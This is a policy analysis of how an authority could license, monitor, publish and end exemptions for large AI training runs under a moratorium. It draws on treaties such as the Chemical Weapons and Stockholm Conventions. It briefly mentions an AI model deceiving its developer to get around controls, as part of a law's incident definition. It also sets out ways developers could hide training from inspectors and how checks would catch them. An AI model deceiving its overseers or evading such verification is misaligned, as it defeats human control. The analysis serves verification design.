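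The public procedure would transfer more easily. An AI authority could publish a summary of each application, take comments for 30 days, hold part of the hearing in public and explain its decision in writing. Fredrickson noted that NIH had limited means of protecting companies' confidential data. This would be a bigger problem for AI because training methods can be dangerous to publish. The authority would therefore have to hear the technical evidence in private.

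Local committees could handle small fine-tuning experiments under a general authorisation, as university biosafety committees did with routine work. Inside an AI company, though, most members would be employees with shares, and they could outvote the two outside members. The outside members should be able to send any case to the national authority without a majority.

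## Declarations and reports during an exempted run

An authority that exempts a large training run, unlike NIH, needs records that both it and rival governments can check. Suppose the health institute's adapted public model missed the agreed standard for diagnosis, the institute applied again, and the authority licensed the full run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The institute would have to file its first report weeks before training began and its last when it deleted the final copy of the model.

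### Who reports, and when

Article IV(2) of Scher and colleagues' November 2025 draft requires the developer's government to report any run above 10^22 FLOP to the technical body before the run starts, and makes no exception for exempted runs. The technical body then shares information about the run with the United States and China so that they can make their own checks.

Passing reports through a government takes time. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to give 180 days' notice of changes at certain facilities, and US rules require those facilities to notify the government 200 days ahead. That 20-day margin does little harm there, but the health institute would complete a third of its training run in that time. A developer should therefore report to its national regulator and the technical body at the same time.

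The draft sets almost no deadlines for reports on a run. The table shows a possible schedule for the institute.

| Duty | What the institute reports | Deadline | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance declaration | Site, chips, code, data, FLOP ceiling, list of permitted changes | 60 days before the start | Inspectors visit the site and sample the data |
| Start notice | Start time, chip serial numbers, final code, emergency contacts | 2 days before the start | Inspectors compare it with the declaration |
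| Progress reports | FLOP, chip-hours and data used; test results | Automatic record every 4 hours, signed summary every week | Inspectors rerun samples and read power meters |
| Notice of changes | What changed, when and why | Same day if on the permitted list; otherwise before the change | Inspectors compare versions of the code |
| Incident report | What happened and what the institute has done | 24 hours | Inspectors visit and read the logs |
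| Final report | Totals, test results, and every copy of the model | 30 days after the end | Inspectors check that the chip-hours add up |
| Custody report | Copies, access and later training | Every 90 days; 30 days before any transfer | Inspectors examine the storage site |

### The chemical treaty's rules for Schedule 1

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a much fuller schedule. It allows states to make small amounts of the chemicals on its most restrictive list, Schedule 1, which includes nerve agents such as sarin. The Federation of American Scientists' *Annex on Implementation and Verification* reproduces the rules:

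- States may use these chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, such as testing gas masks, and only in amounts that the purpose justifies.
- A state may not hold more than 1 tonne in total at any time, or acquire more than 1 tonne in a year.
- A state must make them at a "single small-scale facility", except for up to 10 kilograms a year at certain other approved sites. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine have nothing to declare.
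- No reaction vessel at the small-scale facility may exceed 100 litres, and all the vessels larger than 5 litres may not exceed 500 litres together.
- The state must declare a new facility at least 180 days before it opens, and give the same notice of any change to it.
- The state forecasts each year's production at least 90 days before the year begins, and reports the actual figures within 90 days of its end.
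- Inspectors visit the facility and monitor it with instruments, under an agreement that the state concludes before the facility opens.

A moratorium could likewise limit each country to one approved site for exempted runs. Inspectors could then concentrate on that site, and a run above the cap anywhere else would be a violation whatever its purpose. Limits on the site's power and cabling would be equivalent to the limits on vessels, because a building with power and cabling for 1,460 chips cannot secretly house 15,000.

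However, the treaty's deadlines are too slow for AI. If a facility made too much of a chemical on 1 January, the annual report might not show it until the end of March the following year, whereas the institute's run lasts only 60 days. Six months' notice is reasonable for a new data centre but impossible for a change made mid-training.

The annual report lists how much of each chemical the facility produced, received, used, shipped and stored, so inspectors can check whether the figures add up. They could check a developer's chip-hours the same way, but not the trained model, because a developer that sends a copy abroad still has the original.

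### Before training starts

The advance declaration lets inspectors check the application against the site. Under the draft, the government must give the technical body's staff supervised access to all the training data, at the site or through a secure system the body has approved. A log records who looked at what, and safeguards prevent copying. Inspectors may not remove data or storage devices. These rules would matter a good deal to the institute, whose data include a trillion tokens of medical records and journals.

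In the start notice, the institute confirms that it is about to run the same code that reviewers read. The notice could include a cryptographic hash of the code, a short string that is calculated from a file and changes if the file does. Inspectors would calculate the hash of the code on the institute's machines and compare the two hashes.

The notice should also include a new count of the chips. The draft requires governments to update their chip registers every 90 days, so a 60-day run could start and finish between two updates. A separate rule requires 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval before anyone moves AI chips, which should reveal most additions. But inspectors would still need to count the chips to find any that arrived without notice.

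The EU AI Act already requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting a compute threshold, or of learning that it will, according to the Commission's *Article 52*. The Commission's *General FAQ* gives the threshold as a cumulative 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's guidelines state that notice may be due before training ends, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The Act's reasoning, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, is that developers allocate computing power in advance and so can tell whether they will cross the threshold.

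This notice would not replace a declaration under a moratorium. The institute's run is less than a third of the EU threshold. The Act also excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. A laboratory that trained a deceptive model for safety research and never released it would probably not have to report anything to the Commission, however large the run.

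In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 similarly called for developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the federal government, but President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

### Progress reports and checkpoints

During training, developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters at one moment. If a machine fails, they can restart from the latest one. The draft requires governments to give the technical body checkpoints, including the final model, on request, but does not specify how often developers must save them.

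The institute's run uses 3 × 10^24 FLOP over 60 days, or 5 × 10^22 a day. If it saved a checkpoint every three days, it would use 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP between checkpoints, which is more than the draft's cap for post-training. The institute could use its chips to modify a public model between checkpoints, then resume the licensed run and blame the lost time on a fault.

The institute would have to save a checkpoint at least every 4.8 hours to keep each gap below 10^22 FLOP, the size at which the draft starts to require approval. Saving one every four hours would produce 360 checkpoints. At two bytes per parameter, each checkpoint of a 50-billion-parameter model takes up 100 gigabytes, so the full set would need 36 terabytes. Saving the extra information needed to resume training exactly would take several times as much space, but storage would still be a small part of the cost of the run.

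The institute could keep these copies at the site and send the technical body only their hashes every four hours. If inspectors later opened a checkpoint, they could use its hash to confirm that nobody had changed it since the institute reported it. Keeping the copies at the site would also respect the institute's promise that no copies of the model would leave the building.

A hash shows that a file is unchanged but not that the reported training produced it. For that, inspectors can start from one checkpoint, repeat the declared training and see whether they get the next one. Two honest runs can differ slightly because of rounding, so the technical body would need to set a tolerance. Repeating everything would cost as much as the original run, but a random sample can be enough. Three hidden days would cover 18 of the 360 intervals. If inspectors repeated 20 intervals chosen at random, the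 chance that they would pick at least one false one is about:

1 − (1 − 18/360)^20 ≈ 64%

Those 20 intervals make up 5.6 per cent of the run, so about 80 H100-equivalents could repeat them in 60 days. A 95 per cent chance of detection would require repeating about 59 intervals.

Finding a place to do this is harder. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose a data centre that all the governments involved trust not to leak the code and data, but call this "a tall order". Inspectors could instead use some of the institute's own chips, if they could show that nobody had tampered with them.

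Weekly summaries would add what the automatic records leave out, such as test results and explanations of faults. New York's RAISE Act requires large frontier AI developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. On that schedule, the institute's run could end before the first summary was due.

### Changes and pause orders

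The draft's list of pre-approved changes might allow the institute's engineers to skip a damaged batch of data or lower the model's learning rate. They would need new approval to add data or enlarge the model.

The licence should limit the total change as well as each step. If the list let the institute replace 1 per cent of its data at a time, 20 replacements could change a fifth of the data without anybody reviewing the result. Inspectors can find unreported changes to the code by comparing its current hash with the one in the start notice.

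If monitoring shows "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the technical body can order a pause until it considers the run safe. It can also pause a whole class of runs, so a discovery at one laboratory could stop similar projects elsewhere. The draft sets no limit on how long a pause can last. A pause does little technical damage, because the developer can resume from the latest checkpoint, but at $2 per chip-hour, leaving 1,460 chips idle would cost about $70,000 a day.

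The institute's licence requires tests after every 10^24 FLOP, so it must test on days 20, 40 and 60. A pause order on day 21 would leave two-thirds of the training undone, but one on day 60 would come after the training had finished.

As worded, the pause clause does not cover missing reports, because a missing report gives no information about the model's abilities. Another article requires operators to switch off AI hardware when the technical body cannot be sufficiently sure that nobody is using it for banned work. This requirement could cover a serious gap in the records, but a licence should state how long a gap can last before training must stop.

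### Incident reports

Existing AI laws give developers from a day to about two weeks to report an incident. The EU AI Act requires reports "without undue delay". The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which developers of general-purpose AI can follow to show compliance with the Act, sets more precise deadlines. California's SB 53 allows 15 days from discovery, according to the text published by CounselStack. From 1 January 2027, developers in New York will have 72 hours, under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). The table shows how much training the institute could do before each deadline.

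| Incident and rule | First report due within | FLOP at the institute's pace |
|---|---|---|
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury (California and New York) | 24 hours | 5 × 10^22 |
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure (EU code) | 2 days | 1 × 10^23 |
| Other critical safety incidents (New York) | 72 hours | 1.5 × 10^23 |
| Serious security breach, including theft or escape of a model (EU code) | 5 days | 2.5 × 10^23 |
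| A death (EU code) | 10 days | 5 × 10^23 |
| Other critical safety incidents (California) or other serious harm (EU code) | 15 days | 7.5 × 10^23 |

Under California's normal deadline, the institute could complete a quarter of its run before reporting. Even New York's deadline would allow more training than the draft's post-training cap. These deadlines may suit products already in use, where investigators need time to work out whether a model caused the harm. During an exempted run, the institute should report within 24 hours with whatever it knows and add the causes later.

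The EU code has a sensible procedure for those later reports. The developer updates its first report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then within 60 days sends a final report that includes a root cause analysis and any related pattern of near misses. Developers keep the records for at least five years. The Commission published a form with matching fields in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

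The event that starts a reporting period can matter as much as the period's length. A developer that must report within days of "discovering" an incident may be tempted to investigate slowly. New York's 72-hour period can also start when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, which leaves less room for delay.

New York's definition of an incident is too narrow for exemptions, though. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers stolen model weights only if the theft results in death or injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, about 33 times as many as the institute's run, and does not apply to academic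 research at New York's accredited colleges.

An exemption licence should instead list events that staff can identify without judging harm. For the institute, these could include access by anyone outside the twelve named staff, any internet connection, a missing chip or storage device, and a test score above the forecast range. Staff could then report an event before they knew whether it was serious.

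### The final report and custody of the model

The final report should account for all the computing time at the site. Scher and Thiergart call this "compute accounting". A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, verifiers check the register, and the operator then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a banned run.

The institute's 1,460 chips would supply about 2.1 million chip-hours in 60 days. At the planned efficiency, each chip-hour provides 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP. A hidden run of 10^22 FLOP would therefore take about 7,000 unexplained chip-hours, or 0.33 per cent of the total, and reaching the post-training cap would take about 70,000, or 3.3 per cent. Large clusters can easily lose that much time to faults and restarts, so the institute would need evidence that chips it reported as idle really were idle.

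After training, the authority's main concern is the model itself. The draft lets the technical body request the final model but sets no rules for storing it. A copy at the technical body's offices would give thieves a second target, which testing the model at the institute would avoid.

The checkpoints need protection too. The one from day 55 would probably be nearly as capable as the finished model, so keeping all 360 as evidence would mean guarding many useful models. Once inspectors finish their checks, the institute could delete most of the checkpoints and keep their hashes. It could encrypt the rest so that opening them required keys from both the institute and the technical body.

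The chemical treaty also has a useful rule for transfers. Both governments must give notice at least 30 days before a Schedule 1 chemical moves between them, and the recipient may not pass it on to a third country. They may wait until the time of transfer to give notice if the shipment is 5 milligrams or less of the toxin saxitoxin for medical or diagnostic use. A model has no equivalent of a harmless small quantity, since one copy is enough to make more.

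A custody rule should also require notice of any later training, even a small fine-tuning experiment. Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the institute's model, that threshold would be 10^24 FLOP, ten times the draft's post-training cap.

When the institute no longer needs the model, it should report that it has deleted every known copy. The draft requires a certificate when someone destroys an AI chip, and inspectors can watch the destruction. They can also watch the institute wipe its disks, but a deletion certificate cannot prove that nobody made a secret copy earlier.

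### How false or missing reports would show

A developer could under-report the computation it uses. For example, the institute's engineers could raise the chips' efficiency from 40 to 55 per cent and process nearly 14 trillion tokens while reporting 10 trillion, and the number of chips and days would still match the declaration. But an inspector who timed a short stretch of training without warning would find that each step took about 27 per cent less time than the declared speed implied. Rerunning sampled intervals of the run would also reveal extra training between checkpoints.

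The technical body can easily spot late reports if it logs when each one arrives. An automatic record sent every four hours commits the institute to one account of what its chips did. If the records stop for two days, staff have time to invent an explanation, although they would still need to support it with checkpoints that inspectors could reproduce. The technical body should therefore ask about a missed record within hours and send inspectors if the next one is also missing.

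Comparing records can reveal errors that are not apparent in either record alone. If the institute's log shows its chips idle for three days but the power meter shows them drawing about a megawatt, roughly what 1,460 H100s use at full load, one of the records is wrong. Matching records don't prove that a run is lawful, because the same amount of power could train a different model. Scher and Thiergart expect power readings alone to be a poor guide to what chips are doing if a government is trying to hide it.

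Honest developers will also produce some mismatches, because clocks drift and meters fail. If each daily comparison had a 1 per cent chance of an innocent mismatch, the chance of at least one during a 60-day run would be 1 − 0.99^60, or about 45 per cent. Revoking a licence after a single mismatch would therefore punish many honest developers. Inspectors could ask for an explanation within a day, then repeat the affected intervals, and order a pause if the results still disagreed.

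## Public registers and their limits

The November 2025 draft has no public register of exemptions. The health institute's reports would reach only its national regulator, the technical body and, through that body, the United States and China. Everyone else would have to take the exemption on trust. A public register would list every exemption with the main facts about it, so that other governments, scientists and citizens could count them and judge the reasons for them. The Stockholm Convention, a treaty on long-lasting pollutants, already has one for its exemptions.

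A register would also help with enforcement. If a journalist or a foreign intelligence agency discovered a large training run with no entry, they would have grounds to call for an inspection. A hospital that found a suitable model in the register could also ask to use it instead of applying to train another.

### What an entry could contain

The table gives one possible rule for each field.

| Field | Benefit of publishing | Risk of publishing | Possible rule |
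|---|---|---|---|
| Holder | Readers can spot favouritism and repeat applicants | Thieves learn whom to target | Publish before the run |
| Purpose | Scientists can suggest a smaller method | Competitors learn of plans early | Publish a general description before the run |
| Size | Anyone can add up the exempted FLOP | Rivals can estimate the model's strength | Publish a range before the run |
| Site | Local people know what is nearby | Attackers know where the model is | Publish the country; give governments the address |
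| Dates | Readers notice runs that go on too long | Thieves get a timetable | Publish the quarter first, exact dates afterwards |
| Conditions | Staff and outsiders can report breaches | Security conditions may reveal weak points | Publish all but the security details |
| Reasons | Later applicants can demand equal treatment | A good explanation may describe a dangerous method | Publish an edited version before the run |
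| Dissent | Readers see how close the decision was | Members may come under pressure | Publish votes and objections without names |
| Results | Others need not repeat the run | Others may copy the method | Publish after a security review |

The reasons for a decision are the hardest part of a register entry to edit for publication. Suppose a pilot model could design toxins until its developer removed one dataset, and the board approved the full run because of that change. A full explanation would reveal which dataset gave the model that ability. The authority could instead state, without naming the dataset, that the developer had removed hazardous data and that two reviewers had confirmed the effect.

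Publishing dissent would be less novel. The NIH committee on recombinant DNA voted in open meetings, so outsiders knew when it had split 9 to 5. But an AI board would have only nine members, so readers could probably guess who had written an unsigned objection about security.

### What a rival could calculate

Even a short entry can reveal more than the developer intended. Suppose the register listed the institute's 1,460 H100-equivalents and its 60 days of training, but not the FLOP. A rival would know each chip's rated speed and could assume that the institute used between 30 and 50 per cent of it. The lower estimate is:

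1,460 × (9.89 × 10^14) × (5.18 × 10^6 seconds) × 0.3 ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

At 50 per cent, the same calculation gives about 3.7 × 10^24. The true figure, 3 × 10^24, is near the middle of that range.

This would not reveal the model's design, because 3 × 10^24 FLOP could train 50 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens or 100 billion parameters on 5 trillion. But if the register also gave the exact FLOP, the rival could calculate that the institute ran its chips at 40 per cent of their rated speed. A public health institute might not care, but an AI company would, because rivals could use that percentage to estimate its training costs.

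The register could give the training compute of each exempted run as a range, such as 1 to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and leave out the number of chips. The authority could still publish the exact total compute for all exempted runs each year, so that readers could check it against any annual limit. A determined government might still estimate the number of chips from the site's electricity use.

### The Biosafety Clearing-House

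The *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety*, a treaty under the Convention on Biological Diversity, is probably the best model for an open register. It covers the movement of living modified organisms, such as genetically modified seeds, across borders. Article 20 requires each member state to submit its final decisions on importing or releasing these organisms, along with summaries of its risk assessments, to an online database called the Biosafety Clearing-House.

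An applicant can ask the importing country to keep information confidential, but must justify this on request. If the country disagrees, it has to consult the applicant and offer an internal review before it discloses anything. Article 21, as the Convention on Biological Diversity publishes it, also lists four items that do not qualify as confidential:

- the applicant's name and address
- a general description of the organism
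- a summary of the risk assessment
- methods and plans for responding to an emergency

With a fixed list like this, the authority does not have to argue about the basic facts in every case. For AI, the first three items would become the holder, a general description of the run and a summary of the safety case. The fourth needs more care. Neighbours of a field trial need to know what to do if seeds escape, but a thief could use a full plan for stopping a training run to find out who could raise the alarm. The register could list the events that would halt the run and leave out the names and methods.

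The database relies on governments to fill it in. Each state appoints one national office to manage its records, according to a factsheet from the Biosafety Clearing-House. The member states have since urged one another to post all the required information and check their existing records for accuracy, according to the Clearing-House's page on Article 20, which suggests that the records were incomplete. An AI authority could avoid this problem by making a licence valid only once its entry is online, which would give the developer a strong reason to press officials to publish it.

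### Secrecy in chemical inspections and export licensing

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) publishes far less. Its *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* allows it to release general information about how the chemical weapons treaty is working, but releasing anything about a particular state normally requires that state's consent. Member states routinely receive one another's declarations, so rival governments can check each other even though citizens cannot.

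The OPCW's confidentiality policy (2017) has three classification levels, based on how much damage a leak would do. A state chooses the level for the information it supplies. The classification lasts indefinitely unless the state sets an end date, and nobody can lift it without the state's written consent. Inspectors can read the most sensitive papers, such as site plans and process diagrams, at the facility without taking them away.

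The policy forbids states from using secrecy to conceal violations. An AI treaty could copy that rule and the practice of leaving papers on site, but it should not make classification indefinite by default. Classification could lapse after three years unless the developer's government gave a reason to extend it.

American export licensing is just as closed to the public. In 1999 the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control asked the Commerce Department for its records of applications to export goods with both civilian and military uses to China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia. The department released totals but withheld most of the details. The group sued, pointing out that the law keeping such records secret had expired before it made the request. In *Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control v. United States Department of Commerce* (2003), the D.C. Circuit still upheld the refusal,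 over one judge's dissent, because Congress had clearly wanted the information to stay confidential.

Congress has since replaced that law but has kept the details from the public. The *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025) requires a yearly report to two congressional committees with the applicant, item, buyer, estimated value and decision for each application. The report covers only buyers in arms-embargoed countries, such as China, that also appear on one of two lists of restricted companies. Everyone outside those committees gets only the aggregate statistics. Exporters still worry about leaks. One lawyer told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that a company might be able to sue over a leak, but its reputation would already have suffered.

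Published totals can show a sudden change in policy, such as a collapse in approvals, but nobody can use them to judge whether a particular approval was justified. That limit may be tolerable for shipments of machine tools, but it is much less tolerable for exemptions from a moratorium, because there would be few of them and one mistake could affect everyone.

### What AI developers leave out

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments. Developers may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* adds that they must justify the redactions.

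California exempts developers' reports of safety incidents from its public records laws (Skadden, *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, 2025). From 2027 the state will instead produce a yearly report that combines and anonymises the information (Wilson Sonsini, *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers*, 2025). Anonymity would not work well for exemptions to a moratorium. If an authority had granted only one licence for a medical model, an anonymous report that thieves had copied a medical model would identify the developer.

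The redactions in Anthropic's risk reports show what a developer may want to hide, although the company issues these reports under its own safety policy. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic redacted a whole appendix, including the title. METR, which reviewed part of the report, saw a version with five passages withheld from the public. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR tried to mark each conclusion that relied on non-public evidence.

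In August, Anthropic left one incident out of a report entirely. It had asked its own model, Claude, to review the report, and it published the review. Claude rated the missing incident among the most informative about alignment and objected that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic called Claude's criticisms fair.

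In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) praised Anthropic for disclosing so much, but only on the assumption that it was "not silently omitting the worst of it". Readers cannot question an omission they do not know about. A register should therefore mark every redaction, give its legal ground, and record whether an outside reviewer has read the hidden text.

### Publication as a condition of permission

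An authority could go further and grant exemptions only to developers that agree to publish their research. The idea comes from *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that AI Futures Project released in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040.

The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* makes almost all frontier research public immediately, including algorithms, code and experiments, but keeps model weights and some training data locked inside the data centres. To make weights hard to smuggle out, it limits outgoing information to about 1 megabyte a second and records everything that leaves in a public database. At that rate, a model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would take about 46 days to copy out. The health institute's 100-gigabyte model would take only 28 hours, so smaller models would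 need a much lower limit.

The plan's main purpose is to improve government decisions. Most of the experts who have seen the latest evidence work for the companies that governments are trying to regulate. Publication would also make a risky discovery less rewarding, because competitors would get it at once.

A METR researcher who writes for the blog Planned Obsolescence supports the idea from experience. While METR was preparing a report on risks at AI companies, only a small group of its staff could discuss the evidence for months. Once the companies finished their redactions, colleagues outside the group quickly raised considerations it had missed. The researcher concedes that full transparency would wipe out very valuable trade secrets and much of the US lead over China.

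The plan also considers less transparent versions. In one, American and Chinese auditors work inside the data centres, and the only things that may leave are reports both sides have approved, model weights bound for the data centres that serve users, and the researchers themselves. In the strictest, the researchers cannot leave or communicate with anyone outside. The plan roughly estimates that 67 per cent of algorithmic progress would leak under full transparency, 47 per cent under the auditors' version and 14 per cent under the strictest, but notes that its writers are not security experts. If these estimates are even roughly right, redacting reports protects less than a developer might hope, because researchers still know the ideas when they leave.

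The group's domestic proposal applies the same principle only to the share of computing power it would reserve for safety research, which could rise from 5 per cent to perhaps 25 per cent once the rules were working. AI Futures Project would approve a few exceptions to publication in advance, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers who wanted to redact more would have to persuade outside auditors, who would see the full records and have instructions to make sure any progress in capabilities became public.

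A moratorium authority should have auditors withhold stronger training methods and publish the rest, because publishing the stronger methods would defeat the purpose of the ban. The developer would then keep an advantage over its competitors, so the licence would also have to forbid it from using the unpublished methods elsewhere. That would be hard to enforce once its staff had learned them.

### Objections to open research

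A commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement argued that the plan would make the most dangerous knowledge public. Researchers might discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make limits on large data centres useless. The commenter wanted to restrict such knowledge to researchers with security clearance and to place American and Chinese experts in each other's laboratories.

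Another participant replied that both governments would then know the algorithm, and each could use it in secret. Someone else thought small laboratories were unlikely to make such a discovery, since about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power. One of the scenario's authors answered that secrecy would make it harder for the public to assess risks, but was open to stricter limits if there was political support for them. The commenter's objection is stronger under a moratorium than under Plan A, because developers can use any published efficiency gain to achieve more below the cap.

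Another criticism is that seeing a problem does not settle what to do about it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* notes that the plan has no procedure for deciding which research to ban. In the scenario, a dispute over a Chinese company's work ends with the American and Chinese presidents bargaining and threatening each other. One of the plan's authors replied that even this would be better than the present situation, and invited suggestions for a better structure. A register has the same weakness unless readers who find an unjustified exemption have somewhere to report it.

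The plan also acknowledges that companies might avoid experiments that could embarrass them, since they could not hide the results. For exempted runs, the register could list the planned tests before training starts. A developer that later skipped a listed test would have to explain why.

Publication can also distort research. AI Futures Project warns that companies might keep their best code out of any experiment they had to publish, leaving safety researchers to study outdated systems.

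### Tiered access and delayed publication

With tiered access, the public would see the basic entry, governments and vetted scientists would see most of the application, and only inspectors and board members would read the code, at the developer's site. This would let more people check the authority's reasoning without revealing the method to everyone, but each extra reader could leak it. If each reader has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of leaking in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 10 per cent with 20 readers and 63 per cent with 200.

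Citizens would also have to trust readers the authority had chosen. These vetted scientists should therefore be free to disagree publicly with a decision, even if they cannot give all their reasons.

Delayed publication needs no vetting, and it works well for facts that soon lose their value to a competitor or thief. Once the institute had moved its model to another site, for example, the old address would matter much less. But if an entry appeared three months late, a 60-day training run would be over before anyone could object, so the holder, purpose, approximate size and reasons have to be public before training starts.

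Delayed publication is least suitable for dangerous methods. If training efficiency kept tripling every year, a developer could match the institute's run a year later with about 10^24 FLOP, the training cap. After two years it would need about 3.3 × 10^23, well inside the monitored band. Far more developers could then lawfully use a recipe that the authority published, so methods should stay in the restricted tier until reviewers decide that they are safe to release.

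## Expiry, renewal and revocation

The health institute would need permission both to train its model and to keep it. Training takes a few months, but hospitals might use the finished model for years. If one expiry date covered both, the institute would either have years in which it could start another training run or have to delete a useful model soon after finishing it. A licence should therefore set separate expiry dates for training the model and for keeping it.

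### Ending by date, by FLOP or by event

An expiry date is easy for inspectors to check, but it is a poor limit on a run's size. The institute needs 60 days at full speed to finish its licensed run, and a sensible authority would allow about 90 in case of faults. If no faults occurred, the institute's 1,460 chips could do 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP in those 90 days, 50% more than the licence permits.

A FLOP ceiling directly limits the amount of training. But a licence with only a ceiling never expires if the developer doesn't train, so the developer could leave it unused for years.

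The licence could also end after a listed event, such as a test score above the forecast range or the release of a public model that meets the agreed standard for diagnosis. This rule matches the reasons for the exemption most closely, but people can disagree about whether the event has happened. Naming the test and the tester in advance would prevent most of these disputes.

The authority could combine the limits. The institute's permission to train might end four months after the grant if the run has not started, 90 days after the run starts, when training reaches 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or after a listed event, whichever comes first.

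### Why unused permits should lapse quickly

An unused permit becomes more powerful as training methods improve. If the FLOP needed for a given capability fall by a factor of *r* each year, a permit for *N* FLOP that has waited *t* years is worth this many FLOP at the time of the grant:

*N* × *r*^*t*

Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate of threefold a year, but the rate is uncertain. A moratorium that restricted research on training methods might slow it, while AI systems that do research could speed it up. The table shows what the institute's permit for 3 × 10^24 FLOP would be worth at several rates.

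| Yearly improvement | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 4.2 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Threefold | 5.2 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| Fivefold | 6.7 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 7.5 × 10^25 |
| Tenfold | 9.5 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^26 |

If the authority accepts growth of up to 50 per cent, the permit can wait ln 1.5 / ln *r* years, which is about 4.4 months at the threefold rate and about two months at the tenfold rate.

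If the authority enforces the licence strictly, newer methods would not help the institute, because the licence covers only the code and data that reviewers read. But after a long wait the institute would probably ask to update its code, and officials might treat the update as a minor change. At the threefold rate, a run under the training cap could also produce an equally good model after a year, and the institute would then no longer need an exemption.

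### How exemptions end under the Stockholm Convention

When the parties to the Stockholm Convention add a pollutant to the treaty, they can list uses that may continue for a time. The Stockholm Convention's *Revised review process for entries in the Register of Specific Exemptions* sets out what happens next:

1. A state registers for a listed use by writing to the secretariat. Nobody has to approve the registration.
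2. The registration expires five years after the treaty's rules on that chemical take effect, unless the state chose an earlier date.
3. A state that wants longer must justify its need at least 12 months before the last conference of the parties that precedes the expiry date.
4. The secretariat sends the request to all parties and observers, who have about five months to submit evidence. It then reports on alternatives at least three months before the conference.
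5. The conference can extend the exemption by up to five years.
6. Once no state is registered for a use, no state can register for it again.

The Stockholm Convention allowed exemptions for the flame retardant hexabromocyclododecane in polystyrene building insulation. The convention's *Expiration of specific exemptions* lists seven parties that registered for this use. The European Union, which reported 13,000 tonnes a year, stopped in August 2017. The exemptions of Brazil, Czechia, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye expired in November 2019, South Korea's in October 2020 and China's in December 2021. The convention's conference then decided to close this use, and the uses of two pesticides, to new registrations.

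Only one party, South Korea, has ever requested an extension, according to the Stockholm Convention's *Requests for extension of an exemption in the Register*. EU Monitor reports that South Korea had banned the manufacture, import and sale of firefighting foams containing two groups of chemicals but still had stockpiles. In 2025 the convention's Conference of the Parties gave it four more years, until 2 June 2030. Four countries and the European Union had sent information between July and October 2024, before South Korea revised its requests that December, according to the Stockholm Convention. An AI authority should reopen comments whenever an applicant substantially changes its request.

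The rule against new registrations gradually closes the exceptions, but it would need to change for AI. A training run lasts months, so the class of medical models might close as soon as the first run ended. The authority could instead close a class after two years without an application.

The parties can also undo a closure or grant a longer exemption from the start. In 2023 they agreed to ban UV-328, a chemical that protects plastics from sunlight. Two years later they reopened that decision to exempt sealing tape and adhesives for aircraft, according to South Africa's Department of Forestry, Fisheries and the Environment. IPEN, a network of environmental groups, called this unprecedented in the treaty's history and blamed pressure from industry. Replacement parts containing UV-328 may remain exempt until as late as 2044, according to the Stockholm Convention's *Specific Exemptions*. IPEN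 (2025) had argued that no exemption should initially last more than five years.

### One extension under the Minamata Convention

The Minamata Convention on mercury sets a firmer limit. Under Article 6, an exemption normally expires five years after the phase-out date for the product or process. The conference of the parties can extend it once, by up to five years, and no exemption can last more than ten years past the phase-out date. A state requesting an extension must describe what it is doing to end its need for the exemption.

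Fourteen parties registered exemptions, and none had withdrawn one by July 2025, according to the Minamata Convention's *Extension of exemptions pursuant to article 6 of the Convention* (2025). Thirteen had product exemptions due to expire that year. Only Bangladesh, India and Thailand asked for more time. The conference agreed to all three requests in the Minamata Convention's *Decision MC-6/7* (2025), and the other ten parties' product exemptions ended on 31 December.

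Several delegates had doubted that the requests met the treaty's criteria, and the African group wanted clear procedures for future requests, according to the Zero Mercury Working Group (2025). The Minamata Convention's *Decision MC-6/6* (2025) set a timetable for these. States should preferably apply six months before the meeting, and must apply at least two months before.

The extensions were narrower than the original exemptions. India's first exemption covered every listed product, but its extension covers four groups, including switches and measuring devices, according to the Minamata Convention register. Bangladesh received different end dates for different products.

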